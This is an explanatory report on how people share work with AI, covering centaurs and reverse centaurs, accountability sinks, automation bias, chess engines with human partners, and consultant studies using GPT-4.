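# Centaurs and accountability sinks: the human role in work shared with AI

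## What the two arrangements are

When an organisation brings artificial intelligence (AI) into a job, someone usually stays on to work with it. That person's tasks, and their responsibility when the work goes wrong, can vary widely even when the software is the same. Writers on automation call two of these arrangements the centaur and the reverse centaur.

Two hypothetical translators use the same translation program. One is a freelancer. She runs the repetitive parts of a manual through the program, translates the marketing copy herself, rewrites whatever she dislikes, and checks the whole text against the original before sending it to her client. The other works for an agency and has an eight-hour shift to approve 90,000 words that the program translated overnight. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading, reading the translation once would take over six hours. Comparing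 it with the original would take more than twelve, even if nothing needed fixing, so he skims. His name goes on every file, and if a drug leaflet gives the wrong dose, the client will want to know who approved it.

### The names

The freelancer is a centaur, a person who directs an AI tool, decides when to use it and keeps the final decision. The agency translator is a reverse centaur, a person who has to serve as the machine's assistant and keep to its pace. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, credits "centaur" to automation theorists and gives chess grandmasters paired with software as the example. "Reverse centaur" is his own term, which he used at least as early as 2021 in *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a post on his blog, Pluralistic. The post describes warehouses where robots carry items and people pick them, a task robots are bad at. A worker who walks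 the aisles picks about 100 items an hour, while one in the automated warehouse picks over 300 because the robots set the pace. These pickers don't approve or sign anything, so a reverse centaur need not be a reviewer.

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, a post from September 2025, Doctorow uses himself as an example of a centaur. He wanted to quote something he half remembered from a podcast, so he ran 30 hours of audio through a transcription model on his laptop, searched the text, and checked the quotation against the recording.

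In 2021 Doctorow defined a centaur as a human and a machine that did more together than either could alone, but by 2025 he defined it as a person with a machine to assist them. The later definition is safer because it leaves performance to be measured instead of assuming it. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A centaur may achieve neither, and Doctorow grants that people who choose their own tools sometimes choose badly.

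Two names are also rather few for the variety of real jobs. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, sets out five positions, from purely human to purely AI. The centaur comes second and the "minotaur", in which the AI drives the work while people supervise, handle exceptions or carry the formal responsibility, comes fourth. The scheme is conceptual and isn't based on measurements, but Jadad usefully warns that an organisation can slide from centaur to minotaur as a system gets more capable and people challenge it less, even if every job title and sign-off stays the same. The freelance translator could make the same shift without an employer pushing her.

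The phrase "human in the loop" describes both translators, so it doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements. It means a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The phrase comes from engineering and has no agreed author. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define it more loosely, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They report that over forty government policies in the United States require some kind of human involvement or oversight. Human oversight is the wider requirement, in law or in an organisation's own rules, that a person can monitor, understand, correct or stop an AI system. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the machine's answer with their own.

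Reviewers often fail to override the machine when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes research with Kathleen Mosier that gave the tendency its name in the 1990s. The two psychologists distinguished omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow the machine without checking or despite what their other instruments show.

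In one of the experiments, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. On six events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. Blind faith probably doesn't explain this, because the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94. The aided group still did better over the whole task, with about 89 correct responses to the other group's 84.

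The participants were students earning course credit, not airline pilots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found a closely related problem, complacency, in experts as well as novices. It appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, and the review concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

A person who misses an error may then take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. (An early version of the paper went online in 2016.) A car's crumple zone gives way to protect the driver, and the operator similarly takes blame that could otherwise damage the technology's reputation. Elish drew the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power, and it applies whether or not anybody planned for the operator to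 be blamed.

### Two meanings of "accountability sink"

The last of the shared terms is the most confusing, because people use it in two senses that are nearly opposite.

Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, introduced the term "accountability sink" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In Salon's interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. The book's example, which 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* reproduces at length, is an airline passenger who has lost their seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant can't do anything about it, and company policy doesn't allow the passenger to speak to someone who can. The attendant is only applying a rule written by someone who is nowhere near the gate.

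Working Library's reading note *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies as writing that, to work, an accountability sink has to break the link between the reactions of the people affected and how the system operates. The note gives the example of a hotel where an executive cuts the cleaning staff and a guest arrives to find no room ready. The clerk can offer a voucher, but nothing the guest says at the desk will reach the executive.

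Davies does not think all such sinks are bad. He told Salon that he spent about a year writing a book on how terrible managers were before he had to admit that a modern economy cannot run on individuals who decide everything personally. A judge who follows the written law and ignores her own prejudices hands her decision to a policy, and most people want her to. Davies objects to the loss of feedback, because people at the top stop learning what their decisions do and those at the bottom find it intolerable that nobody listens.

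Doctorow borrowed the phrase "accountability sink" from Davies, with credit, and applied it to a person, a freelancer whose byline appeared on a newspaper's AI-written reading list. In Doctorow's view, the freelancer was "being paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes." People who complain reach nobody in Davies's version, but in Doctorow's they immediately reach someone, though probably not the person who could have prevented the error. For simplicity, this report uses "accountability sink" for a person whose main function is to answer for a system's errors, and "Davies's sink" for the arrangement Davies described.

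One workplace can easily contain both. Suppose the drug leaflet does go out with the wrong dose. The client complains, and the agency finds the translator's approval on file and drops him. He was the agency's accountability sink. But nobody quite chose the quota that had one person approving 90,000 words in a shift. The sales team promised a delivery date, a scheduling program divided the words by the number of translators, and the software company's contract disclaims errors in the output. Nobody has to defend the quota, and it stays in place. Blaming the translator helps to keep it there, because people tend to stop looking for causes once they have found a culprit.

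Researchers have noticed the same pairing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older industrial disasters, describes a single pattern in which responsibility is pushed onto operators and users while accountability becomes diffuse across a complicated system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing emergencies, defines the moral crumple zone alongside the "responsibility gap", where nobody can attribute a harm to any single agent because so many people and components contributed to it.

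In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that institutions can use AI without creating such gaps. They attribute "ethics sinks", their name for structures in which responsibility dissipates, to design decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it. Their argument is theoretical and draws mostly on Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, so it shows that an accountable design is conceivable but not how often anyone builds one. If they are right, particular people are responsible for the translator's quota, even if finding them takes some work.

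### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Davies also states a "fundamental law of accountability", which is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as they can change it. This is plainly false as a description of organisations, which punish people for things they could not have changed. The term "moral crumple zone" describes this. The law works better as a standard, because blaming people for what they could not change is unfair. It is also fairly useless, since replacing the agency translator would leave the next one with the same 90,000 words.

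Applying the standard means finding out how much power the person has and comparing it with what they stand to lose, which takes four questions.

1. Who chooses how the machine is used? Some of the biggest decisions come before there is any output to review: whether to use the system at all, for which tasks, and how fast.
2. Does the person have the time, information and skill to check it? Nobody can correct a mistake they have no means of seeing.
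3. Can the person change the outcome? A reviewer may spot an error and lack the authority to override it, or have the authority on paper and pay a price for using it.
4. Who bears the loss? It may be the reviewer's job or licence, the employer's money, or the health of a patient who had no say in any of this.

Crootof and colleagues, who are lawyers, similarly think that a human in the loop might legitimately be responsible if that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The fourth question lets us compare the first three answers with who bears the loss. If the loss falls on someone whose answers to the first three are poor, that person is probably an accountability sink. If someone has plenty of power and never bears a loss, one of Davies's sinks may be shielding them.

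Limited power is not necessarily unjust. In the traditional bargain of public service, as Schmitz and Bryson describe it, officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. The agency translator has also given up discretion but still carries the blame.

The answers to all four questions are matters of degree, and a centaur can do badly on some of them. For example, a freelancer who takes on a language she reads poorly has full control over her software but little ability to check its output.

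### Three functions of the human

Organisations often leave open what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a regulator might want a human in the loop, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs. Three of the nine matter most for telling a centaur from an accountability sink.

One purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much the reviewers helped. The 44 percent error rate also shows that the review was a weak check.

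Another is legitimacy. People affected by a decision want reasons from someone they can argue with. In a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI took part in it. A human can therefore make a decision more acceptable without improving it. The explanation the human gives may have little to do with how the system reached its result.

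The third function is to absorb blame. This requires only the reviewer's name on the file. The reviewer doesn't have to read anything or give reasons, and the arrangement works as well for the organisation when they check nothing as when they check everything.

One person can serve all three functions at once, so people move from discussing one to discussing another without noticing. For example, *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, reports that participants wanted a human in the loop and presents this as a demand for accountability. In support, one participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, then read the summary and found that it described something completely different. Had she not read it, the participant said, the client might not have got the right care plan. This is an argument about accuracy, and it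 supports giving social workers time to read. The social worker could have satisfied a rule that only made her accountable for the summary just as easily by signing it unread.

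## Chess players with computers

Doctorow's example of a centaur, the grandmaster with chess software, goes back to an experiment by Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Computers seemed good at the parts of chess that people found hard and bad at the parts people found easy, so he wondered how the two would play as partners. Kasparov (2010) describes the experiment in *The Chess Master and the Computer*.

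In June 1998 Kasparov played six games in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had a PC running an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. They could try a move on the PC before playing it on the board, but they always made the final choice themselves. They drew the match 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers.

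Kasparov explained the result by saying that he normally calculated tactics better than Topalov, but now both of them had a machine to do it. Six games are too few to prove this, and he complained that the clock left them little time to consult the machines. But the result was an early hint that an engine might shrink the gap between stronger and weaker players.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

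In 2005 the chess site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. The favourites included Hydra, a chess supercomputer, and several grandmasters with their own engines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both Hydra machines, running on 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated early.

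A team called ZackS won the Freestyle Chess Tournament. Many people following the event assumed a grandmaster was behind the name, and some suspected Kasparov. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and 1381. A chess rating is a number calculated from past results, and grandmasters are usually around 2500 or higher. The two amateurs had three ordinary computers. They beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5 in the final, where he had help from a strong colleague and computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

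Kasparov drew a lesson that people have repeated ever since: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination also beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

That is a lot to conclude from one tournament, especially as ZackS won only one game of the final and drew the other three. The result probably wasn't just luck, because ChessBase later listed Cramton among the finalists of the eighth event in the series. But the machines did better in later events. Among ChessBase's reports, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes a win for a team running Hydra, and *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) describes a 32-processor machine that played on its own and came first in a qualifier that year.

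"Weak human" is also a little misleading. Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess without a computer, but they knew their engines extremely well, and Stephen had played hundreds of engine games to test the opening that won the final. The "process" Kasparov described was largely their skill with engines.

### What the human did

The two men explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They started each move with a short list of candidates, usually three or fewer, which came from their own experience or from moves that several engines agreed on. They split the list and each explored different lines. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the scores from two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge, so when the scores differed they had some idea which was more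 reliable.

They also tried to get past what programmers call the horizon. An engine follows each line for a certain number of moves and then scores the resulting position, so it can miss something important that happens just afterwards. A person can play the moves out on the screen and restart the engine from the later position. In the game that decided the final, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square. Later, Fritz scored the position as slightly better for Dobrov while they were opening up the side of the board where they went on to win.

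Correspondence chess is a clearer example. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) goes through a game he won in a 2017 tournament against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion.

On move twelve, Edwards shifted a bishop one square to aim it at a pawn next to Lobanov's king. Even after days of analysis, engines scored this as a blunder, because within a few moves Black could trap a white knight at the edge of the board and win it. But once the knight was trapped, White could give up the bishop for the pawn and draw the king into the open. Edwards had written a book about that sacrifice. When he ran the engine from the position after the bishop takes the pawn, it scored White as winning.

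Edwards had done all this before the game began. Lobanov noticed the problem two moves too late, gave up a knight to avoid the worst of it, and lost anyway. Edwards supposes that engines drop a line early if it seems to lose, and so never reach the move that rescues it. His contribution was to suspect that a particular rejected line deserved another look. The engine checked it, and without that check he could not have trusted the idea against an opponent who also had an engine.

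### Whether chess skill helps

Edwards is a strong player, and his knowledge of chess clearly mattered in that game, but Cramton and Stephen managed with much less. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) looked for the general pattern in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*.

The researchers collected data from the official centaur tournaments held up to 2017 and from engine tournaments, in which the programs play by themselves but people choose them and adjust their settings. They identified the players, sometimes from aliases, and kept the 112 who belonged to the international chess federation. Then they found the same people's ordinary tournament games since 2000 to compare how each person did with and without a machine.

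In ordinary games, a player rating about 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the data) was associated with a chance of winning about 22 percentage points higher. In 905 centaur games, a player's rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning and only a tiny effect on the chance of losing. The engine's strength didn't predict the result either, presumably because anyone could download a top engine cheaply or for free.

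A player's earlier record in centaur chess predicted success, and a record one standard deviation better went with a 7.6-percentage-point higher chance of winning. Using past results to predict later ones is somewhat circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost less often. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1,994.

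This fits Kasparov's lesson, with some limits. The players chose to enter these tournaments, and nobody assigned them to play with or without an engine. Their average rating was slightly over 1,800, so the results don't show how a beginner would do. They show that extra chess skill stopped helping people who already had a fair amount.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) isolated one part of the centaur's job, which is choosing between the person's move and the machine's when they differ. Maia, a program that learned to imitate human players, stood in for the human. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose the same move, the team played it, and when they differed, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a third engine, Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. With partners of roughly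 equal strength, the average scores were:

| Who chose when Maia and Leela disagreed | Score per game |
|---|---|
| No one (Leela played alone) | 0.35 |
| No one (Maia played alone) | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A network that learned from game results which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

All three managers produced synergy. At its strongest setting, the strong engine would have scored 0.94 by playing the games itself, yet as a manager it got the team only to 0.50, so anyone who had such an engine would do better to let it play. Shoresh and Loewenstein's explanation is that it judged each move as if it would be playing the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would be, and they often couldn't follow up properly.

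The trained network did better even though it chose a partner by looking only at the position, without seeing the two suggested moves. It had learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein think a human manager with no knowledge of the game would probably fail.

They then repeated the test with the same Maia and increasingly strong versions of Leela. At the first step, both the engine and the trained network still improved on Leela alone, but after that neither did. The oracle still gained a good deal, so Maia must have suggested some valuable moves, but they were rare and the realistic managers couldn't identify them. The simulation may understate what a good centaur can do, because real centaurs can do more than choose between two moves, as Edwards's bishop shows.

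### Stronger engines and more draws

As chess engines improved, centaurs lost their obvious lead over computers playing alone. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen already found it hard to see much advantage in a centaur. In 2017 an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. One tournament doesn't settle which is stronger, and Kasparov still said that year that a centaur with the right operator could beat the top machines.

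In correspondence chess, most games end in draws. Of the 136 games in the final of the 32nd world championship, which finished in October 2022, 119 were draws. Edwards took the title with two wins and 14 draws, finishing ahead of three other players with the same score on a tiebreak.

Few of the 17 decisive games were won by better play. Thirteen were losses by Steffen Bock, who withdrew. According to *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by a player with a master's title in correspondence chess, one of the other four losers resigned a level position, two made one-move blunders, and only one was outplayed. Edwards's two wins were against Bock and against Miroslav Michálek, who gave away a knight for nothing. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a second article from 2023, Edwards attributes one of his wins to a clerical error.

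For the next final, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because a former world champion, A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that officials will decide some of the unfinished games when a player dies, according to SKSCR's *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025), a Czech summary of that year's congress.

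The blogger concludes that correspondence chess is futile as a contest between people, because Stockfish will defend any sound position. A human can steer the game towards certain kinds of position, but a centaur is hardly stronger than the engine alone, and that small edge depends on the human knowing when not to interfere. The blogger expects almost no chance of beating a player rated 1200 who follows Stockfish from a sound opening.

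Edwards disagreed, at least in his magazine article. He argued that engines still plan badly when the pawns lock together and the pieces need long manoeuvres behind them. His example is a 119-move game from the final against Sergey Osipov. For long stretches the engine gave a dozen or more moves exactly the same score, even when he ran it for five days or longer on each one. So Edwards made his own plan, which was to force Osipov to advance one particular pawn. By his count, it took 37 moves to make the pawn advance one square. The next advance would have taken more than 50, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. So he tried something else, and the game was drawn.

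This is hard to interpret, because Edwards found a plan that the engine didn't, but the plan didn't win, and Osipov defended with an engine too. Edwards also blames the poor results of Russian players in a recent team event mainly on sanctions that kept them from getting powerful computers, which suggests that hardware matters at least as much as judgment. In his second, gloomier article, he treats the win over Lobanov as belonging to the time before engines used neural networks, and describes slow manoeuvring like that in the Osipov game as perhaps the main hope people have left.

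The draws are weaker evidence than they seem about whether the human adds anything. Better play produces more draws with or without computers. According to The Spectator (2022), 75 percent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, against less than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. If two good engines can hold nearly any normal position, then players will draw whether or not they improve on the engine's moves. Organisers of engine tournaments avoid this problem by choosing unbalanced starting positions. A poster in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* says the ICCF is now trying the same with highly rated players. Playing skilled centaurs against the same engines running alone, from unbalanced positions, would be a much better test than another championship in which most games are drawn.

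Some people conclude from this that centaurs are a passing stage, lasting only while the machine is strong enough to help but weak enough to need help. Kasparov similarly says that contests between people and computers were interesting for about ten years, after the machines stopped being too weak and before they became too strong. The conclusion is probably right in practice for chess, where people can now contribute mostly before the game, by choosing openings and setting up engines. Krakowski and colleagues found that people with better records in engine tournaments lost fewer engine games, though they had data on only 122 of those games. The oracle's results suggest that a weaker partner can still have something to offer long after anyone is able to identify it.

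### How far the comparison with work goes

De Cremer and Kasparov (2021), writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, applied the lesson about process to companies. Edwards also draws lessons for work from chess but is less optimistic, and expects accounting, medicine and law to come under stress within a decade.

A good process is unusually easy to find in chess, however. The goal never changes and every game ends with an undisputed result, so Stephen could play hundreds of test games and learn from each one which ideas worked. A translator who approves a leaflet may never hear that the dose in it was wrong. Work also involves conflicting goals and situations that no earlier data cover. Krakowski and colleagues point out that engines completely replaced chess skill in the tournaments they studied, while other jobs may keep a use for the old expertise. Perfumers, for example, now work with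 data scientists but still have to smell the perfume. Chess players can also always go back to playing without computers, while a company whose competitors use AI may not have that choice.

The chess centaur also has far more control than most people who work with AI. Edwards picks his engines and his openings, can overrule any suggestion, and sometimes spends five days on a move. The agency translator has almost none of this control. We can therefore learn little from people like Edwards about work in which an employer sets the pace.

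We can learn nothing about accountability from these games, because the player who trusts the engine too much or too little is the one who loses. Michálek lost half a point through his slip. He had no client to complain and no employer who had set his quota, so nobody needed to ask who was responsible.

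## Management consultants with GPT-4

Most office work has no final score, so researchers testing whether AI improves it have to set the tasks and grade the answers themselves. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this kind, carried out in May and June 2023 at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, using OpenAI's model GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the numbers are out of date, but the ways people used it have probably dated less.

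### The shoe and the clothing company

The study included 758 consultants, about 7 percent of the firm's total. Each first did a task without AI, so the researchers knew roughly how good each consultant was. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to it. Taking part counted towards annual bonuses, and the committee that oversaw their careers heard who had done best, so the consultants had good reason to try.

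About half of the consultants, 385, got 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market, and the tasks included listing at least ten ideas, analyzing the market, and writing slogans, a press release and a memo on why the shoe would beat its rivals. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1 percent faster.

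The working paper reported a gain in quality of about 40 percent. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). In the data for the published version, the average grade rises from 4.4 out of 10 to 5.8 or 5.9, a gain of about a third.

Consultants who had scored below average on the first task improved their scores by 43 percent with GPT-4, while those who had scored above average improved theirs by 17 percent. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

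The other 373 consultants got a business case about a clothing company called Kleding. Its chief executive wanted to know which of three brands to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had a spreadsheet, interviews with company insiders, and up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words. The researchers had chosen the problem so that GPT-4 would give a convincing but wrong answer.

Of the consultants working without AI, 84 percent picked the right brand, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using it, an average difference of 19 percentage points. Graders still thought the notes to the chief executive were better written when consultants had used GPT-4.

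The 19-point gap doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because it comes from one problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to design such a problem, which suggests GPT-4 could handle much of what consultants do even in 2023. But the result shows that skilled, motivated people can do worse with a good tool than without it.

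### The jagged frontier

The "jagged frontier" in the paper's title is the boundary between what AI does well and what it doesn't. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. GPT-4 could write a decent sonnet but couldn't reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words, even though a person would find counting the words much easier than writing a sonnet. GPT-4 had trouble with the count because it processes text in chunks called tokens, which don't match up with words.

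The consultants therefore couldn't rely on their own sense of difficulty. Picking a brand from a spreadsheet and some interviews looks like something a machine that writes good market analyses should be able to do. They couldn't judge an answer by the quality of its writing either, because GPT-4 wrote just as confidently when it was wrong. The introduction to GPT-4 didn't protect the consultants who received it. Some consultants may also have stopped trying, as recruiters did in an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua when their AI was good.

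The chess amateurs Cramton and Stephen could learn their engines' weaknesses over many games, but a consultant might make only a few big recommendations a year and never learn how the rejected options would have turned out. The frontier also moves with each new model, so someone who had learned GPT-4's weaknesses would have had to start again with its successor.

### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

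A follow-up study, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), analysed nearly 5,000 interactions between GPT-4 and 244 of the consultants. According to Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, the task was to recommend one of a fictional company's three brands in a memo to the chief executive. This looks very much like the Kleding case. Nobody told the consultants how to use the AI, and they fell into three groups.

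The largest group, 60 percent, were "cyborgs", who worked with GPT-4 at every stage. They gave it a role to play, broke the problem into parts, objected to its answers and pointed out contradictions. They decided what needed doing but often left the method to GPT-4.

Only 14 percent were "centaurs" in the study's sense, which is narrower than Doctorow's. They did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 to get background information, learn methods and polish their writing. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a summary from the same Harvard institute, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, got the formula, and then did the calculation in Excel.

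The remaining 27 percent were "self-automators". They pasted the data and instructions into one or two prompts and used GPT-4's output. Of these, 44 percent (about 12 percent of everyone in the study) changed nothing, and the rest made only small edits.

Candelon and colleagues classify the groups by who decides what to do and who decides how. This leaves a fourth possibility, in which the machine chooses the task and the person carries it out, but no consultant worked that way. The researchers suggest that people who give up control over the task tend to give up control over the method too. A simpler explanation is that people seldom work this way, as Doctorow's warehouse pickers do, unless an employer makes them.

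| Group | Share of consultants | Chose the right brand | Persuasiveness of the memo | Skills gained, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Most often | High | Knowledge of the business and its methods |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Less often | High | Working with AI |
| Self-automators | 27% | Less often | Lower | None |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.)

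The cyborgs' errors are the most instructive because many of these people tried to be careful. They asked GPT-4 to check its own work, received a confident defence of the wrong answer, and sometimes believed it. Comparing two engines with different weaknesses, as Cramton and Stephen did, is a much better check than asking one engine twice.

Candelon and colleagues recommend working like a centaur for important decisions where accuracy matters most. But the consultants chose their own way of working, so the differences between the groups don't prove that the method caused the results. Consultants who are good at analysis may be more likely both to do the calculations themselves and to get them right, so telling a self-automator to use Excel might not help much.

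The task also favoured the centaurs if it was the one designed to make GPT-4 fail, because people who relied on GPT-4 less had an advantage. The groups could easily have ranked differently on the shoe tasks. Only about 34 of the 244 consultants, or 14 percent, were centaurs.

The share of self-automators is more informative. The consultants knew that researchers were watching them, had no quota to meet, and could have done the work themselves, yet over a quarter of them handed nearly all of it to GPT-4. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the practice is much more common in many organisations.

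An employer may not notice the difference either, because a cyborg who argues with the AI for an hour before accepting its revised answer can leave the same record of edits and approvals as a self-automator who accepts the first answer.

### What the consultants learned

The researchers think the three groups also differed in what they learned. Centaurs learned more about business by asking specific questions, but learned little about AI. Some of their comments in later interviews suggested that they were deliberately trying not to depend on it. Cyborgs learned how to get more out of GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues say that cyborgs also maintained their existing expertise by staying involved, though according to Walsh they added little to it. Self-automators gained neither business nor AI skills.

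These findings come from conversation records and interviews about a single task, so they can't show whether anyone kept the skills. They also don't show that self-automators lost any. Self-automators could have missed a chance to learn during the hour, but they are unlikely to have forgotten how to analyse a company in that time. Evidence of lost skills is easier to find among doctors, whose performance researchers can measure before and after they start using AI.

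The missed chances could still add up, particularly for junior staff. A junior consultant who never works out a growth rate may become a senior one who can't tell when the AI has got it wrong. Katherine Kellogg, another of the researchers, told Walsh that companies shouldn't leave this to individual employees. She suggested letting new employees experiment with AI and giving them feedback on the results. Later they might get software that shows how uncertain the AI's answer is or makes them answer a few questions before consulting it.

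### One person with AI, or two without

The BCG consultants worked alone, but much office work happens in teams. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble that tested whether AI could stand in for a colleague. In 2024, 791 employees spent a day on real product problems from their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert graders scored their proposals without knowing which group they came from.

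Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations (about 6%) higher, individuals with AI 0.37 (about 10%) higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 (about 10%) higher. One person with GPT-4 therefore did at least as well as two people without it.

The evidence that GPT-4 helped the pairs is weaker. Their average was 0.15 standard deviations higher with AI than without, but a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. Still, about 15 percent of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 6 percent of those from people working alone without AI.

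GPT-4 also gave people working alone some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Among people working alone without it, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff tended to suggest ideas about the market, but this difference disappeared among those who used it. People with AI also reported feeling more enthusiastic and less anxious or frustrated, though feelings after one day with a new tool may not last.

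The experiment measured augmentation but not synergy, because it included no proposals written by GPT-4 alone. This omission matters because over three-quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals came from the AI. The people with AI had also received an hour of training in prompting it. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School during the study and had earlier paid one of the researchers, Karim Lakhani, as a consultant, although the team states that it kept full independence.

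All participants wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. People with AI chose their best idea less often, about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI. Choosing at random would give 20 percent. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because their five were better to begin with.

The researchers offer a few possible reasons. GPT-4 may have praised ideas that a colleague would have questioned, or people may have understood an idea less well when they hadn't thought of it themselves. The experiment didn't test these explanations, but either would be a problem for anyone who expects people to judge the ideas a machine supplies.

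### Testing the machine's judgment

The same researchers conclude that human judgment is still valuable for choosing between ideas. That was reasonable for GPT-4 but may not hold for newer models, whose judgment researchers have started to measure directly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested what scientists call research taste, which includes judgment about which problems to choose, how to design experiments and how to interpret the results. Each model was given eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, while a separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote the code. This separated judgment about experiments from programming skill.

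Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by the computing power spent on experiments. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power has twice the taste. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 with the best human attempt at each problem.

More experts per problem could have raised the human standard. The test also leaves out the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. In the terms of the BCG follow-up, people still decided what to do, while the model decided how. But the BCG centaurs decided how themselves, which probably saved them from GPT-4's mistake. If a model planned better than they did, keeping that decision for themselves could make their work worse.

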